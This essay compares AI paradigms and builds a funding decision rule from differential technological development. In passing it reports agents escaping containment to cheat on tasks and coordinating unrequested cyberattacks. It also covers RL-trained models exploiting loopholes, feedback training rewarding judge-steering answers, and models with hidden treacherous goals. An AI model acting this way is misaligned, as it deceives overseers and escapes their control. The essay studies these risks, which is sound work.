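# Using comparisons of AI paradigms to decide which architectures to favor now

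## The paradigms being compared and the decision they inform

An AI paradigm is a broad way of building AI, defined by what a system learns from and what its training rewards. More than one paradigm might lead to transformative capability, the level at which AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, took the lead. Some researchers think this was lucky, while others think a different kind of system would have been safer. Both views depend on a paradigm counterfactual, a comparison between the AI people built and the AI that would exist if another paradigm had led.

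Comparing AI paradigms can inform decisions that many people still have to make. Philanthropic funders choose which grant proposals to fund, government agencies choose which research programs to open, and laboratories divide computing power among teams. Legislators can write rules that burden one kind of system more than another. Each of them can help a line of research, leave it alone or hinder it, and the right choice depends partly on which kind of AI would be safer if it reached advanced capabilities first.

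Four paradigms come up repeatedly: language models, brain-like reinforcement learners, explicit-utility agents and non-agentic predictors. An example helps distinguish them. Suppose a hospital is planning a trial of a new heart-failure drug and must decide whom to enroll, what dose to give, how many patients to include and how long to follow them. Feedback on this task is poor. In mathematics a checker can verify a candidate solution with very little effort, but in biomedicine, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. So an AI that plans trials has to learn mostly from sources other than the results of its own trials, and the paradigms differ in which sources they use.

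### Language models

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of human text. If the network gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

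That formula contains no goal, but human text is full of people who want things, and a good predictor of such text has to model what they want. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives, including self-preservation.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earned a numerical reward more likely. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. For example, BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes how the company further trained an existing language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, by reinforcement learning on research tasks that physicists had written. This stage can also give a model goals. Bengio and colleagues stress that training on human feedback rewards an answer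 for its effect on the person judging it, which favors answers that steer the judge over answers that merely inform.

Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, in readable text called the chain of thought. Latent reasoning stays in the network's internal numbers and never becomes text. Every language model does some of it, since producing even one token takes many layers of computation. Safety depends partly on how much of a long argument has to pass through the readable text, and on whether that text accurately describes the rest of the reasoning.

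Finally, software runs the model as an agent, in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. The user also supplies a goal in plain words at this stage.

Given the heart-failure drug, a language-model agent would search for earlier trials, write a simulation, draft the protocol and perhaps email hospitals. A supervisor could read its chain of thought to see why it chose a dose. But its training did not reward it for trials that worked, since that would have meant waiting three years for a result. It was more likely rewarded for something like writing protocols that reviewers rated highly, and a highly rated protocol is not always a good one.

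### Brain-like reinforcement learners

No one has yet built a brain-like reinforcement learner, which would learn continuously, plan with a learned model of the world and be motivated by built-in rewards. Steven Byrnes, the main writer on its safety, defines "brain-like" AI in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024) as software that uses the same kinds of algorithms that make people generally intelligent, whether researchers copy them from neuroscience or reinvent them. The definition excludes whole brain emulation and doesn't require imitating neurons. Byrnes expects developers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can.

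Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with no useful knowledge and learns within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. A software version would pair a huge learned network with a much smaller piece of human-written code that computes the reward. The system predicts what will happen next and corrects its model when the prediction is wrong. It also predicts the result of an action it is considering, and acts if that result looks rewarding. The reward it receives changes what it favors next time.

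This kind of system differs from a language model in two ways. It never stops learning, so there is no finished version to test before release, and its reasoning is latent by default, because nothing in the design requires it to reason in words. Developers deliberately set goals through the reward function, but the system's eventual goals may differ from what the code rewards. Byrnes expects "radically nonhuman motivations" as the baseline outcome. A developer can copy the brain's learning algorithms without copying the social instincts that make people care about each other.

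A system like this would learn to plan drug trials much as an experienced investigator does, by running many of them, first simulated and then real. It would keep adjusting as patients' results arrived. Its developers would have to choose a reward. If they chose one point per drug approved, the system might discover that enrolling healthier patients makes the results look better, and the developers would have to notice this from its behavior.

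### Explicit-utility agents

An explicit-utility agent chooses actions by searching for those that score best on a written-down objective, U. For each plan *a*, the agent estimates E[U | *a*], the average score it expects from following that plan, and takes the plan with the highest estimate.

Suppose the hospital's objective gives 10 points for a correct verdict on the drug and subtracts 1 point for every 100 patients enrolled. A 200-patient trial that gets the verdict right 70% of the time scores an average of 7 − 2 = 5. A 600-patient trial that gets it right 95% of the time scores an average of 9.5 − 6 = 3.5, so the agent picks the smaller trial. Because the objective is written out, anyone can see why the agent makes this choice, and that it will give no weight to side effects, which the objective leaves out. The danger is that whoever writes the objective will forget to include something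 that matters.

In such a system, developers mostly train the machinery for predicting outcomes. The best-known modern design close to this type comes from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* sets out six modules, including a world model that makes predictions, a cost module that scores them and an actor that proposes actions. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, gradient descent (the usual method for adjusting a neural network) trains everything except the actor and the intrinsic cost, the part of the score that designers fix in advance. Later systems in this family, as *VJEPA* (2026) describes them, plan by trying out sequences of actions and keeping the one whose predicted results have the lowest cost for a given goal.

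Explicit-utility agents closely resemble brain-like learners, since both plan with a learned model, but they judge plans by different standards. An explicit-utility agent has a fixed standard that people can read, while a brain-like learner develops its own from a history of rewards. LeCun's design has elements of both.

### Non-agentic predictors

A non-agentic predictor estimates what is true or likely and has no goals about what happens. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. Bengio and colleagues call its first step contextualization. If a paper states that a drug lowers mortality, the training data records that the paper's authors claimed this, along with the date and journal. Direct measurements, executed computations and proved statements go in as facts. The predictor then treats a wish or threat in the source text as something to explain,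 which should make it less likely to adopt that wish or threat as its own.

The predictor then learns to estimate P(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability that statement *y* is true in context *x* given the whole dataset *D*. It can answer directly, or it can first propose intermediate statements, assign probabilities to them and average over them, in which case people can inspect the steps. The central rule is that training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no adjustment to the network may depend on what happened after somebody used a prediction. Training therefore doesn't push the predictor to influence the people who act on its answers.

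Any agency is in separate, readable code. That code can propose actions, query the predictor for the probability that each will cause a specified harm, and withhold the answer when the added risk exceeds a threshold. Much of this is still a plan. The paper states requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. Its safety argument covers goals that might arise inside the predictor, but not what people build around it.

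A pure predictor would answer questions about the drug trial and leave the planning to others. A cardiologist could ask how likely a 400-patient trial at a given dose is to detect a 15% fall in hospital admissions, get an answer of perhaps 0.6, and ask again about 600 patients. A programmer could instead write a loop that asks the predictor about a thousand designs and picks the best. The predictor and loop together would then make choices, with the goal of maximizing whatever the programmer specified.

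### Two meanings of "world model"

That loop is also the source of a common confusion about the term "world model." *GURU* (2026), an engineering paper, defines a world model as one that predicts how the system an agent acts on will change, given its present state and an action. O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* that Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, calls the term one of the most "overloaded" in AI. Li uses it for models that learn how light, objects and space behave. In the same story, LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions."

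In LeCun's designs, the world model is one component of a system that acts. The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their outcomes, the cost module scores those outcomes, and the system takes the action with the best score. Bengio's predictor is also a model of the world, but it only answers questions. Even if the two models made identical predictions about the heart-failure drug, only LeCun's would be part of an agent.

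A grant application "to build world models" therefore leaves out what matters most for safety. The funder needs to know what will use the predictions and how hard it would be for someone else to add a planner later. Adding one may not be very hard once an accurate predictor exists.

### Where the paradigms stand in December 2026

Language models trained with heavy reinforcement learning are the leading paradigm. On FrontierPhysics, a test in BenchFlow's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (33.3) and Claude Opus 5.5 (27.4) score highest, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (26.8). Such models work as agents, often on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the top laboratories and do a growing share of AI research, so they will probably help build whatever paradigm comes next.

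Language-model agents also misbehave. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and that coordinated cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Reinforcement learning now shapes these models so heavily that "language model" refers to a different mix of training methods than it did a few years ago, so anyone comparing paradigms has to say which mix they mean.

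Other groups are pursuing different approaches, and several are well funded. LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of former DeepMind researcher David Silver, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and has raised $1.1 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as he explains in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Of the current projects, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab come closest to the brain-like learner, though trial-and-error learning alone doesn't make a system brain-like. LawZero, which Bengio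 launched in June 2025 with philanthropic backing, is much smaller, according to figures in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

A funder who wants a safer paradigm can't assume that everyone building an alternative shares that goal. LeCun, for example, prefers world models because he expects them to work better, and he has no concerns about human extinction, according to an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Another paradigm could also take the lead. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with scaling, better coordination among agents and AI that improves itself.

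### Differential technological development

The usual argument for acting on such comparisons is the principle of differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technology relative to riskier technology so that it arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that someone will probably violate a ban on any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for the most dangerous technologies a single violation could be fatal. People can still affect how fast different technologies develop and, potentially, in what order. Bostrom's examples are developing vaccines before biological weapons, and defenses against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves.

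The same passage contains an early paradigm comparison. Bostrom argues that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main possible exception is that if it matters whether superintelligence comes from uploading (copying human minds into computers) rather than from AI, nanotechnology might be worth having first because it would make uploading much easier. So it can matter how we reach a technology as well as when, and developing another technology first can change how we reach it.

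Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the idea as a principle for governments, companies and funders, citing low-emission energy as the precedent. Their summary, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, separates technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying it, and substitutes deliver similar benefits at lower risk.

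In this scheme, a safer AI paradigm is a substitute, while a tool for inspecting a language model's internals is a safety technology. Bengio's predictor is a substitute when a cardiologist consults it instead of an agent, and a safety technology when it screens an agent's actions from inside the same system. Favoring it as a substitute is a bet that it will be good enough, soon enough, for people to switch to it, while favoring it as a screen is only a bet that it will work with the systems people already have.

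The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the principle but keeps two conditions for using it. People must be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. The paper holds that both are sometimes possible, and the 2022 preprint adds that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. For AI paradigms, the first condition is hard to meet because it requires judging the safety of systems that in most cases nobody has built.

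## Turning a comparison of paradigms into a decision rule

The forum post *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that "We got lucky in a lot of ways with the LLM paradigm." (LLM stands for large language model, and alignment means getting AI to pursue what people intend.) It points out that language models can talk, and have absorbed human knowledge and values, long before they are capable enough to take over. They also need so much computing power that few organizations can compete to build the best ones. Two readers mostly agreed, but one added that neural networks are unusually opaque, and the other that the world has been equally unlucky in how hard companies are racing.

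Even if the post is right, its comparison doesn't settle how a funder should spend the next million dollars. The post compares a history in which language models led with one in which something else did, but the funder is choosing between two futures that share the same past and differ by one grant. Language models that talk and understand human values exist in both futures, so a grant for more language-model research can't add that benefit.

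The danger a rival paradigm poses may also depend on when it arrives. If a brain-like learner had led the field in 2020, its developers would have had no capable AI to help them study it. If one arrives in 2032, language models could monitor its behavior, write its safety tests or serve as one of its parts. Some of this is already happening. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents running on Claude that invent training methods to correct other models' faults, while a separate Claude monitor reads their code and rejects methods that break the rules. A paradigm that arrives late might therefore be less dangerous than if it had led the field, or more dangerous if language models help its developers improve it faster than anyone can study it.

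Turning a ranking of paradigms into a decision requires a further claim about what the decision would cause. In an early example, Daniel Eth compared three routes to human-level AI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a whole brain. Eth argued that nanoscale neural probes could improve safety by favoring emulation over AI based loosely on the brain. That argument could fail even if emulation is safer, because the probes might mostly help people build AI based loosely on the brain.

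### The rule

Suppose paradigm A is currently ahead, paradigm B is the safer alternative, and q is the probability that B reaches transformative capability first. If the risk of catastrophe is rA when A gets there first and rB when B does, the overall risk is (1 − q) × rA + q × rB. Raising q by a small amount, Δq, therefore lowers the overall risk by Δq × (rA − rB).

That is too generous to B, whose advantage might not last. The rule therefore multiplies the benefit by s, the chance that the advantage survives whatever follows. The push might also add risk of its own, by speeding up AI progress in general or by creating an extra competitor. The rule subtracts that added risk, c:

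gain = s × Δq × (rA − rB) − c

Suppose s is 0.5, the push raises B's chances by one percentage point, and B is safer by 0.2. The benefit is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.001, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a catastrophe. If c is above 0.001, it outweighs the benefit and the decision reverses.

A grant half as large would roughly halve both Δq and c, so for small pushes their ratio matters more than the size of the grant. With these numbers, the grant must add less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk for each percentage point of probability it moves toward B.

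### Estimating the inputs

Nobody can observe Δq directly, because nobody sees what would have happened without the grant. The best evidence is how much money and talent B already has, what is holding it back, and how past attempts to steer technology turned out. It also matters whether someone else would have done the same work anyway. Researchers sometimes use this point to excuse work that makes AI more capable, and Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it a dangerous argument, with larger downsides than people assume. If the argument holds, it applies to both sides of the rule. If another team would have built B a month later, the grant causes less acceleration but also changes B's chances less, so a funder who sets c to zero for this reason can't also claim the full Δq.

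Evidence about rA and rB comes from arguments about what each kind of training rewards, experiments, and incidents with existing systems. Both numbers have to describe worlds in which the push itself changed the order in which the paradigms arrive. For example, non-agentic predictors might come first because governments had banned powerful agents. That world would be safer partly because of the ban, which a research grant wouldn't produce.

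It can even be hard to tell which paradigm is safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) reports that some well-informed people find it obvious that brain-computer interfaces are a defensive technology, while others find it obvious that they are offensive. He also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, since it could reduce other risks such as nanotechnology. This doubt shrinks the benefit quickly. If a funder sees a 60% chance that B is safer by 0.2 and a 40% chance that it is riskier by 0.2, the expected difference is only 0.04, and the benefit in the example falls from 0.001 to 0.0002.

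An early version of s appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom argues that developing brain emulations first would probably make the first transition safer, but a second transition, to AI, might follow. Emulations could make that second transition easier to handle because they would already be numerous and fast, but Bostrom still found the total effect unclear. An optimist about s therefore needs to explain how B's lead would help people handle what comes after it.

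B can also lose its advantage without any rival if its developers trade it away for performance. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written a few months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model, describes this happening to language models. Its author had hoped that laboratories would keep to pure language modeling and add only further training that doesn't dramatically raise capability. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to make the models more capable. If this made the models less safe, the original advantage lasted only a few years.

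For c, a funder needs to know how the push changes the pace of AI and how that change affects risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a simple model of how pace affects risk. Two firms race, and risk depends on how far the more capable firm is above a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed g. A firm racing at full speed gains capability at speed 1. If g is 0.25, a month of racing widens the gap by 0.75, and closing it takes a three-month pause. Because only the leader's capability counts, helping a firm that is behind adds no direct risk until it overtakes. In practice, it could add risk sooner by making the leader hurry.

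A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) guesses that 2–5% more total investment in AI would bring artificial general intelligence, or AGI, one to two weeks closer. If each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, speeding up AGI by two weeks raises the risk by about 0.0004, and speeding it up by about five weeks would cancel the benefit of 0.001. Few grants are big enough either to speed up the whole field by five weeks or to raise B's chances by a full percentage point.

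Some people think c can be negative, because using up the easy improvements now leaves fewer for a sudden jump later, when AI is more dangerous. Conjecture rejects this "overhang" argument too. A funder who relies on it should at least estimate how much of today's acceleration would be offset by slower progress later.

### Common mistakes

The rule depends on what each paradigm would be like once it is transformative, but people often judge a paradigm by today's version. A transformative language model will probably have had far more reinforcement learning than the chatbots of 2023. Small prototypes of brain-like learners may look harmless only because they can't do much yet.

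Another mistake is to compare an existing system and its documented failures with an ideal version of its rival. For example, *Superintelligence 27* notes that a brain emulation might have to be a more faithful copy to inherit human values, as people hope it would, than to do economically useful work. A company in a hurry might well stop at the less faithful copy, so that is the version to compare with language models.

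It's also easy to count a benefit twice. If readable reasoning lowers B's risk from 0.25 to 0.2, that 0.05 reduction is already part of rA − rB. Readable reasoning should also raise s only if there's a separate reason to expect later developers to keep the reasoning readable. A predictor that screens language-model agents makes those agents safer even if predictors never become the leading paradigm. That benefit lowers rA, so it belongs in a separate calculation, and it weakens the case for putting predictors first.

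Finally, people leave out how long each paradigm would take. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which accumulate while the world stays in some condition, from step risks, which come with a single transition such as the arrival of superintelligence. It concludes that AI is probably the largest step risk, so one more year of delay might reduce total risk, though a delay of centuries probably wouldn't. If B is safer but takes ten years longer, the other risks that accumulate over those ten years count against it.

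Time also affects how much people know about safety. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a dangerous technology both by developing it, which is risky because development is irreversible, and by waiting, which is undesirable because people are impatient. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that safety knowledge can go out of date. In its model, a fraction e^(−dΔF) of that knowledge survives a capability gain of ΔF. If d is ln 2, half survives one unit of gain and an eighth survives three. Neither early nor late learning is always better, because learning early protects more of the development path, while learning later benefits from stronger models and leaves the knowledge less time to go out of date.

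### Soares's objection

Many researchers have defended work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it advances safety even more. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks most such work does more harm than good. He argues in *A note about differential technological development* that some safety research has to happen in sequence, so adding people doesn't make it finish sooner.

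Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few even if that research also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

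In the decision rule, c therefore depends on how much time there is to spare. Losing two years is fatal if AGI is 26 years away but harmless if it is 30 years away. Nobody knows how much sequential work remains, so a realistic c would average over many possibilities. Even so, Soares is right that two units of safety progress for one unit of capability progress can be a bad trade if extra people could have supplied those safety units later.

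He considers studying the behavior of existing systems parallel work, and developing the right concepts for thinking about minds sequential work. He is much more positive about theoretical work that might also advance capabilities, because it contributes to the sequential work, which he considers the bottleneck.

One commenter, who asked Soares to put numbers on the harm, valued each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence at roughly 0.5–1% of the future. If that period would otherwise last five years, shortening it by four to eight months would cancel the benefit of 0.001 in the example. That is several times the five weeks calculated earlier, which gives an idea of how uncertain c is. Another commenter expects people to build superintelligence before they understand its parts, in which case there would be no such period to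 lengthen.

Others questioned the toy model itself. One commenter suggested that building AGI may also require sequential steps, so research that speeds up only the parallel part might hardly bring AGI closer. The commenter suspected that Soares sees few sequential steps left. Another reply was that a rough "craft" of alignment could be enough for AI at about the human level, which could then help align its successors.

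That last reply has become much more important now that AI does research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if human labor would have been enough to solve the problem, then AIs that match human researchers should be enough too, since they supply more of the same labor and work faster. Some evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy, and compared these with methods that their AI agents developed. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could keep revising their methods and the people couldn't. It also tested the kind of work that Soares considers parallel, where benchmarks show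 whether a method has succeeded.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, focus on the rest. They argue that much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how strongly a dozen overlapping experiments with similar assumptions support the claim that the next model is safe. AI agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Tasks without clear criteria are less common in capability research, where progress is usually easy to measure. Automation could therefore speed up capabilities more than safety, which would make Soares's problem worse.

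Faster researchers also don't remove every delay. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and that more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Copies of one model also tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. These limits apply to capability research as well, so they may give safety researchers some time.

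The amount of sequential work left also depends on the paradigm. Chen and colleagues improved only language models, and it isn't clear how many of the methods would work on a brain-like learner that never stops changing. If few would, some of the sequential research would have to start again for the new paradigm, and the estimate of rB would have to include that extra work.

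## Whether language models are safer than agents trained by reinforcement

The comparison between language models and agents that learn their behavior from reward has more evidence behind it than any other comparison of AI paradigms. But the mix of training used for language models has changed so much that a judgment that was right about them in 2022 may be wrong about today's models.

### The case for language models

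Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in a December 2022 essay that language models are safer than agents trained by reinforcement (reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*). A few years earlier, the most likely path to AGI had seemed to be training such agents from scratch in a wide range of games. They would have pursued simple scores, such as survival or winning, and known little about human values. Developers would have had to write an objective that captured what people want and also teach the agents enough about people to understand it. A language model already knows a lot about people when pretraining ends, so developers can focus on getting it to use that knowledge well.

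Language models can talk before they have strong drives of their own, which *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* considers lucky. This order may also make them safer. Developers can ask a model during later training whether that training is giving it bad drives. They also don't have to define good behavior. If they reward a few hundred honest answers, they can hope that the network connects those answers with the concept of honesty it already has. An agent trained on games has no such concept. Still, a model could understand a value without acting on it, just as con artists understand honesty.

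Nadav Brandes made a different argument in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023): training by prediction pushes a model beyond human ability less strongly than training by reinforcement. A network that learns chess by predicting people's moves gets little reward for playing better than they do, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero was trained to win, with no reference to human level. Brandes also thought that a language model would find it hard to hide a plot. The plan would have to appear in readable text or fit inside the computation of a single token, and later steps would then have to follow it. Brandes saw nothing in pretraining that would reward such scheming. But a later review of the post notes that people went on to build agents out of language models on purpose.

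In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini consider those agents an advantage. They discuss Smallville, a simulated town whose residents store their memories, goals and plans as English sentences. Each day a program passes the important sentences to a language model, which writes the resident's next plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three familiar problems.

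One risk of training agents by reinforcement is misspecified reward. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to flip the brick over instead. The owner of a language agent can write "stack the red brick on the blue one."

Another is wrongly generalized goals, which appear when an agent does well in training but has learned an unintended goal. Agents that learned to open chests when keys were scarce kept collecting keys when there were more keys than chests. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow diagonal line, later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and usually chose the gem. Its training had never distinguished color from shape. A sentence can express that distinction, as well as the one between a means, such as collecting keys, and an end, such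 as opening chests.

The remaining problem is opacity. With a language agent, anyone can open the file and read what it is trying to do.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate that language agents lower the risk of catastrophe about tenfold. They start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk if people build AGI, which multiplies four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then encounter inputs that make them seek power (0.65), that they permanently disempower humanity (0.4), and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 0.1. Lowering the first three to, say, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.15 would reduce it to about 0.01.

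This assumes that the sentences in the file control the agent. But the language model that reads them does nearly all of the agent's thinking, and if training has given the model aims of its own, the file is only one influence on what the agent does. The factor of ten therefore depends on how developers train the model as well as on the software around it.

### What reinforcement learning for capability changes

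Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token. In reinforcement learning, the reward can come at the end of a long sequence, and training gives credit to every token in it. A token that looks odd at first becomes more likely if it helps the model reach a correct answer 5,000 tokens later.

In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (December 2024), Brandes argued that training language models by reinforcement removes most of their earlier safety advantages. This training rewards planning ahead. It no longer ties the model to human ability, because the reward depends on solving the problem. The chain of thought only has to lead to the right answer, even if it doesn't describe how the model got there.

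One commenter replied that rewarding correct answers is about as safe a goal as anyone could choose for a neural network. Brandes agreed that training a model to solve mathematics problems is much less dangerous than training it to accomplish things in the world, but expected the second kind of training to become common soon. Language models now work as agents, so the commenter's point applies to less of what developers do.

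Experiments give some support to both sides. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games, each with a loophole, such as a flawed measure of performance or a chance for the model to evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to. But Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can leave a model's safety guardrails intact. The two results are compatible, because a model can keep refusing to explain how to build a bomb and still cheat on a programming task.

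### Copying behavior and learning from reward

How much reinforcement learning has changed these models depends partly on where their abilities come from. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that they come mostly from copying people, by a mechanism that doesn't exist in brains. He calls it the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior." When the next letter in the pretraining text is "a", training directly makes the network more likely to write "a" in that situation, without requiring any desire to imitate people.

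People learn from others differently than language models do. Someone who watches a skateboarder gets better at predicting what skateboarders do, but takes up skateboarding only if the idea appeals to them. People often copy those they admire and avoid copying those they despise. Byrnes traces such preferences to innate social drives, which work through reward.

A brain-like learner without social drives would treat people as just another part of its environment. Watching a nurse comfort a patient would teach it what comforting achieves without making it want to comfort anyone. A language model that reads thousands of such scenes learns to produce comforting words itself, and it picks up human habits and wishes in the process. An observer can therefore interpret a language model's kindness much as they would a person's, since kindness in human writing is seldom the first step of a betrayal.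 A brain-like learner might be kind only while kindness served its other goals.

Byrnes credits copying with about 99% of a current model's competence and gives a partly invented example. A model might prove a difficult theorem with probability 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after learning from human feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributed about 156 bits (95%) and later training about 8 (5%). Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) supports a similar conclusion, estimating that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

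But some bits matter much more than others. A commenter on Byrnes's follow-up post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), observed that much of the information from pretraining is trivia, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while a model's goals might take very little information to specify. Eight bits are enough to turn a behavior that occurs once in 256 cases into the usual one. Byrnes called the commenter's general position reasonable and said he couldn't calculate from first principles how quickly reinforcement learning would dilute a model's niceness.

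Byrnes describes how the dilution could happen. A pretrained model produces some kindness that lasts, some that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and a good deal of rude or incoherent behavior. Suppose these make up 60%, 2% and 38% of its behavior. Human feedback removes most of the rudeness, but lasting and treacherous kindness look alike to a rater, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1. Training for success by any means then favors ruthlessness. If each round of training doubled the relative share of treacherous behavior, the ratio would reach about 1 to 1 after five rounds. Nobody knows the real rate, and Byrnes expects better training environments to lower it, since the early ones had bugs that let models succeed by cheating.

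### Byrnes's three reasons not to prefer language models

Byrnes considers pretraining safer than reinforcement learning, but answers "No" when he asks whether people should therefore try to reach AGI through language models.

In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes sets language models a very demanding test. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a comparable position went from the Stone Age to modern science, and he thinks today's kind of language model could never do anything similar. Language models have since solved major open problems in mathematics, so it is now riskier to bet against them. He had responded to earlier results of this kind by arguing that mathematicians could understand them with concepts they already had, whereas the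 models in the box would have to invent whole fields and then build others on top of them.

Byrnes also expects that if language models did reach AGI, they would invent the more dangerous paradigm. They might hold back if they were much wiser than people and better at coordinating, but he doesn't particularly expect that. Keeping language models ahead would then only postpone the dangerous transition, though the delay could still be valuable if people used it well. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that developers would probably reach the next paradigm gradually, building weaker versions first and using language models as components. He expects many current safety methods to carry over, including studying a network's internals and restricting what an untrusted AI can do.

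Byrnes is less hopeful about using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones. If a continuously learning system had spent six months planning a company, each of its decisions would draw on knowledge that its supervisor lacks. Checking even one decision in a thousand would then be almost as hard as redoing the whole project.

Byrnes's most important reason is that developers would probably get language models to AGI by removing what makes current ones safe. Reward would determine more of their behavior and human text less, and they would keep learning after release. He argues that a system that learns without human help needs a standard for choosing which new ideas to keep, or its errors will accumulate. That standard works as an objective, and its influence grows as the system learns. If a model's own discoveries added as much training data each year as pretraining did in total, human text would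 be only a tenth of the data after nine years. A more optimistic commenter gave better than even odds that a good character, instilled early and maintained by further training, would survive this process.

For a funder who wants to keep language models ahead of brain-like learners, each of these reasons lowers a different term in the decision rule. If language models can't reach AGI, no grant can make them get there first, so Δq is zero. If they would soon invent the rival paradigm, s is small. If they can reach AGI only by losing their safety advantages, the difference in risk shrinks. The rule multiplies these terms, so a funder who finds each reason half convincing and halves all three is left with an eighth of the benefit.

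### Readable reasoning as a property of the architecture

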